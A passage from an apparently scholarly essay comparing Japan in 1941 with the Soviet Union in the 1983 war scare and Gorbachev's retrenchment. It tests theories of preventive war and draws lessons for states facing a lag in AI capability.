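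Copying American computers had not solved the problem. In the late 1960s Moscow decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360. This gave Soviet engineers access to proven software but tied them to a machine that IBM was already working to replace.

### The war scare of 1983

In 1981 the Soviet security service (KGB) and military intelligence began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB also ran a computer model that scored Soviet power against a fixed American score of 100. A 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that KGB analysts regarded a score of at least 60 as safe. By 1984 the Soviet score was about 45.

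Tension rose through 1983. In March President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence, and Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, called it an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. In November it rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

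American analysts disagreed about how frightened Moscow had been. The CIA judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, but the 1990 review concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

In either case, the scare is evidence about preemption, because Soviet leaders worried that the Americans might attack soon. The public record does not show them considering an attack to stop America's lead in computing. But their fear of attack was connected to their fear of falling behind, because in the KGB model, Soviet decline relative to the United States made an American attack more likely.

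### Gorbachev turns to retrenchment

Mikhail Gorbachev did not retreat immediately after taking office in March 1985. He first tried to speed up economic growth by investing heavily in machinery, aiming to nearly double national income by 2000, while the war in Afghanistan continued.

By October 1986 Gorbachev was telling the Politburo that the Soviet Union could not afford a new round of the arms race and would lose it. The next month the Politburo agreed to aim to withdraw from Afghanistan within two years. In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty that removed a whole class of missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops. A year later he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

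### Four explanations for Soviet restraint

The Soviet Union had about 40,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. Its scientists advised that decoys and extra missiles could defeat an American missile shield for much less than the shield would cost. If the leaders believed them, they would have seen the country's technological lag as a serious threat to its conventional military power and influence abroad, but a much smaller threat to its survival.

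American nuclear weapons made a preventive war pointless for the Soviet Union. The commitment model predicts peace once war would destroy 69 per cent of the prize, and a nuclear war would have destroyed far more than that.

Nuclear weapons cannot explain why Soviet policy changed, though, because they were just as destructive under Brezhnev. The hope of reform explains the change better, because reform offered the leaders another way to stop the decline. In December 1984 Gorbachev told party officials that only a modern economy would let the country enter the new century as a great power. Conciliation would save money and might bring Western trade and technology. Copeland has argued that such expectations of trade helped end the Cold War.

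A changed reference point is harder to establish. Some of Gorbachev's advisers came to judge the country by living standards and its relations with Europe rather than by parity with the United States. But the speeches of 1984–86, before the large concessions, express a wish to catch up, not acceptance of a lower rank. The clearest statements of the new outlook came later, when the government also needed to justify its concessions, so using them to explain the retreat would be circular.

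### Comparing the two cases

| | Japan, autumn 1941 | Soviet Union, 1983–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Nearly certain under the embargo | Likely, but reform might prevent it |
| Depth | Deep | Deep for conventional war and influence, shallow for survival |
| Coding | Loss, high confidence | Loss, moderate confidence |
| Dynamic differentials theory | Concessions, or war once trade expectations are added | Pressure or conciliation, without major war |
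| Commitment-problem models | War | Peace |
| Loss-aversion accounts | War | No attack |
| What happened | War | Pressure, then retrenchment |

All three accounts can explain why Moscow did not attack, so its restraint gives little reason to prefer one over the others. Afghanistan is a better test. Taliaferro's theory predicts that leaders will keep sending troops and money into a failing war on the periphery, as Japan did in China. Soviet leaders did this for several years, but Gorbachev then withdrew. As a new leader, he had less need to defend the original decision, and Soviet losses in Afghanistan were far smaller than Japan's in China.

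Neither government had clearly accepted permanent inferiority, so neither case shows what leaders do once they have. We also cannot determine from two cases which difference mattered most, because Japan and the Soviet Union differed in nuclear weapons, time, leadership and hopes of recovery.

### What carries over to an AI lag

Japan went from embargo to war in little more than four months, while Soviet leaders had years to argue, change course and replace each other. If a great power's leaders expected automated research to put a rival out of reach within a year, their position would be closer to Japan's, and they would have little time to try reform or get used to a smaller role.

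Cutting off a country's chips resembles cutting off its oil, but it slows the country down without bringing it to a halt on a known date. Japan burned part of its oil reserve every day, while chips that a country already owns keep working for years. Japan could also hope to capture oil fields and use them. A state that seized a chip factory would still need foreign machines, materials and engineers to run it, and one that bombed a rival's data centres would only delay that rival.

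A rival's progress in AI can't be measured as directly as the tons of fuel Suzuki counted. The KGB's model shows how officials may respond by reducing a vague decline to one alarming number. An index of the gap between two countries' AI models could similarly alarm leaders who don't know how analysts built it.

Today's leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union is a closer comparison than Japan for all-out war. But the Soviet case offers less reassurance about leaders who expect to stay behind permanently. Gorbachev had reason to be patient because he had a secure deterrent and hoped that reform would let his country recover. A government convinced that it could never catch up in AI would have only the deterrent, and it might lose confidence in that too if it came to believe that AI could find its submarines.
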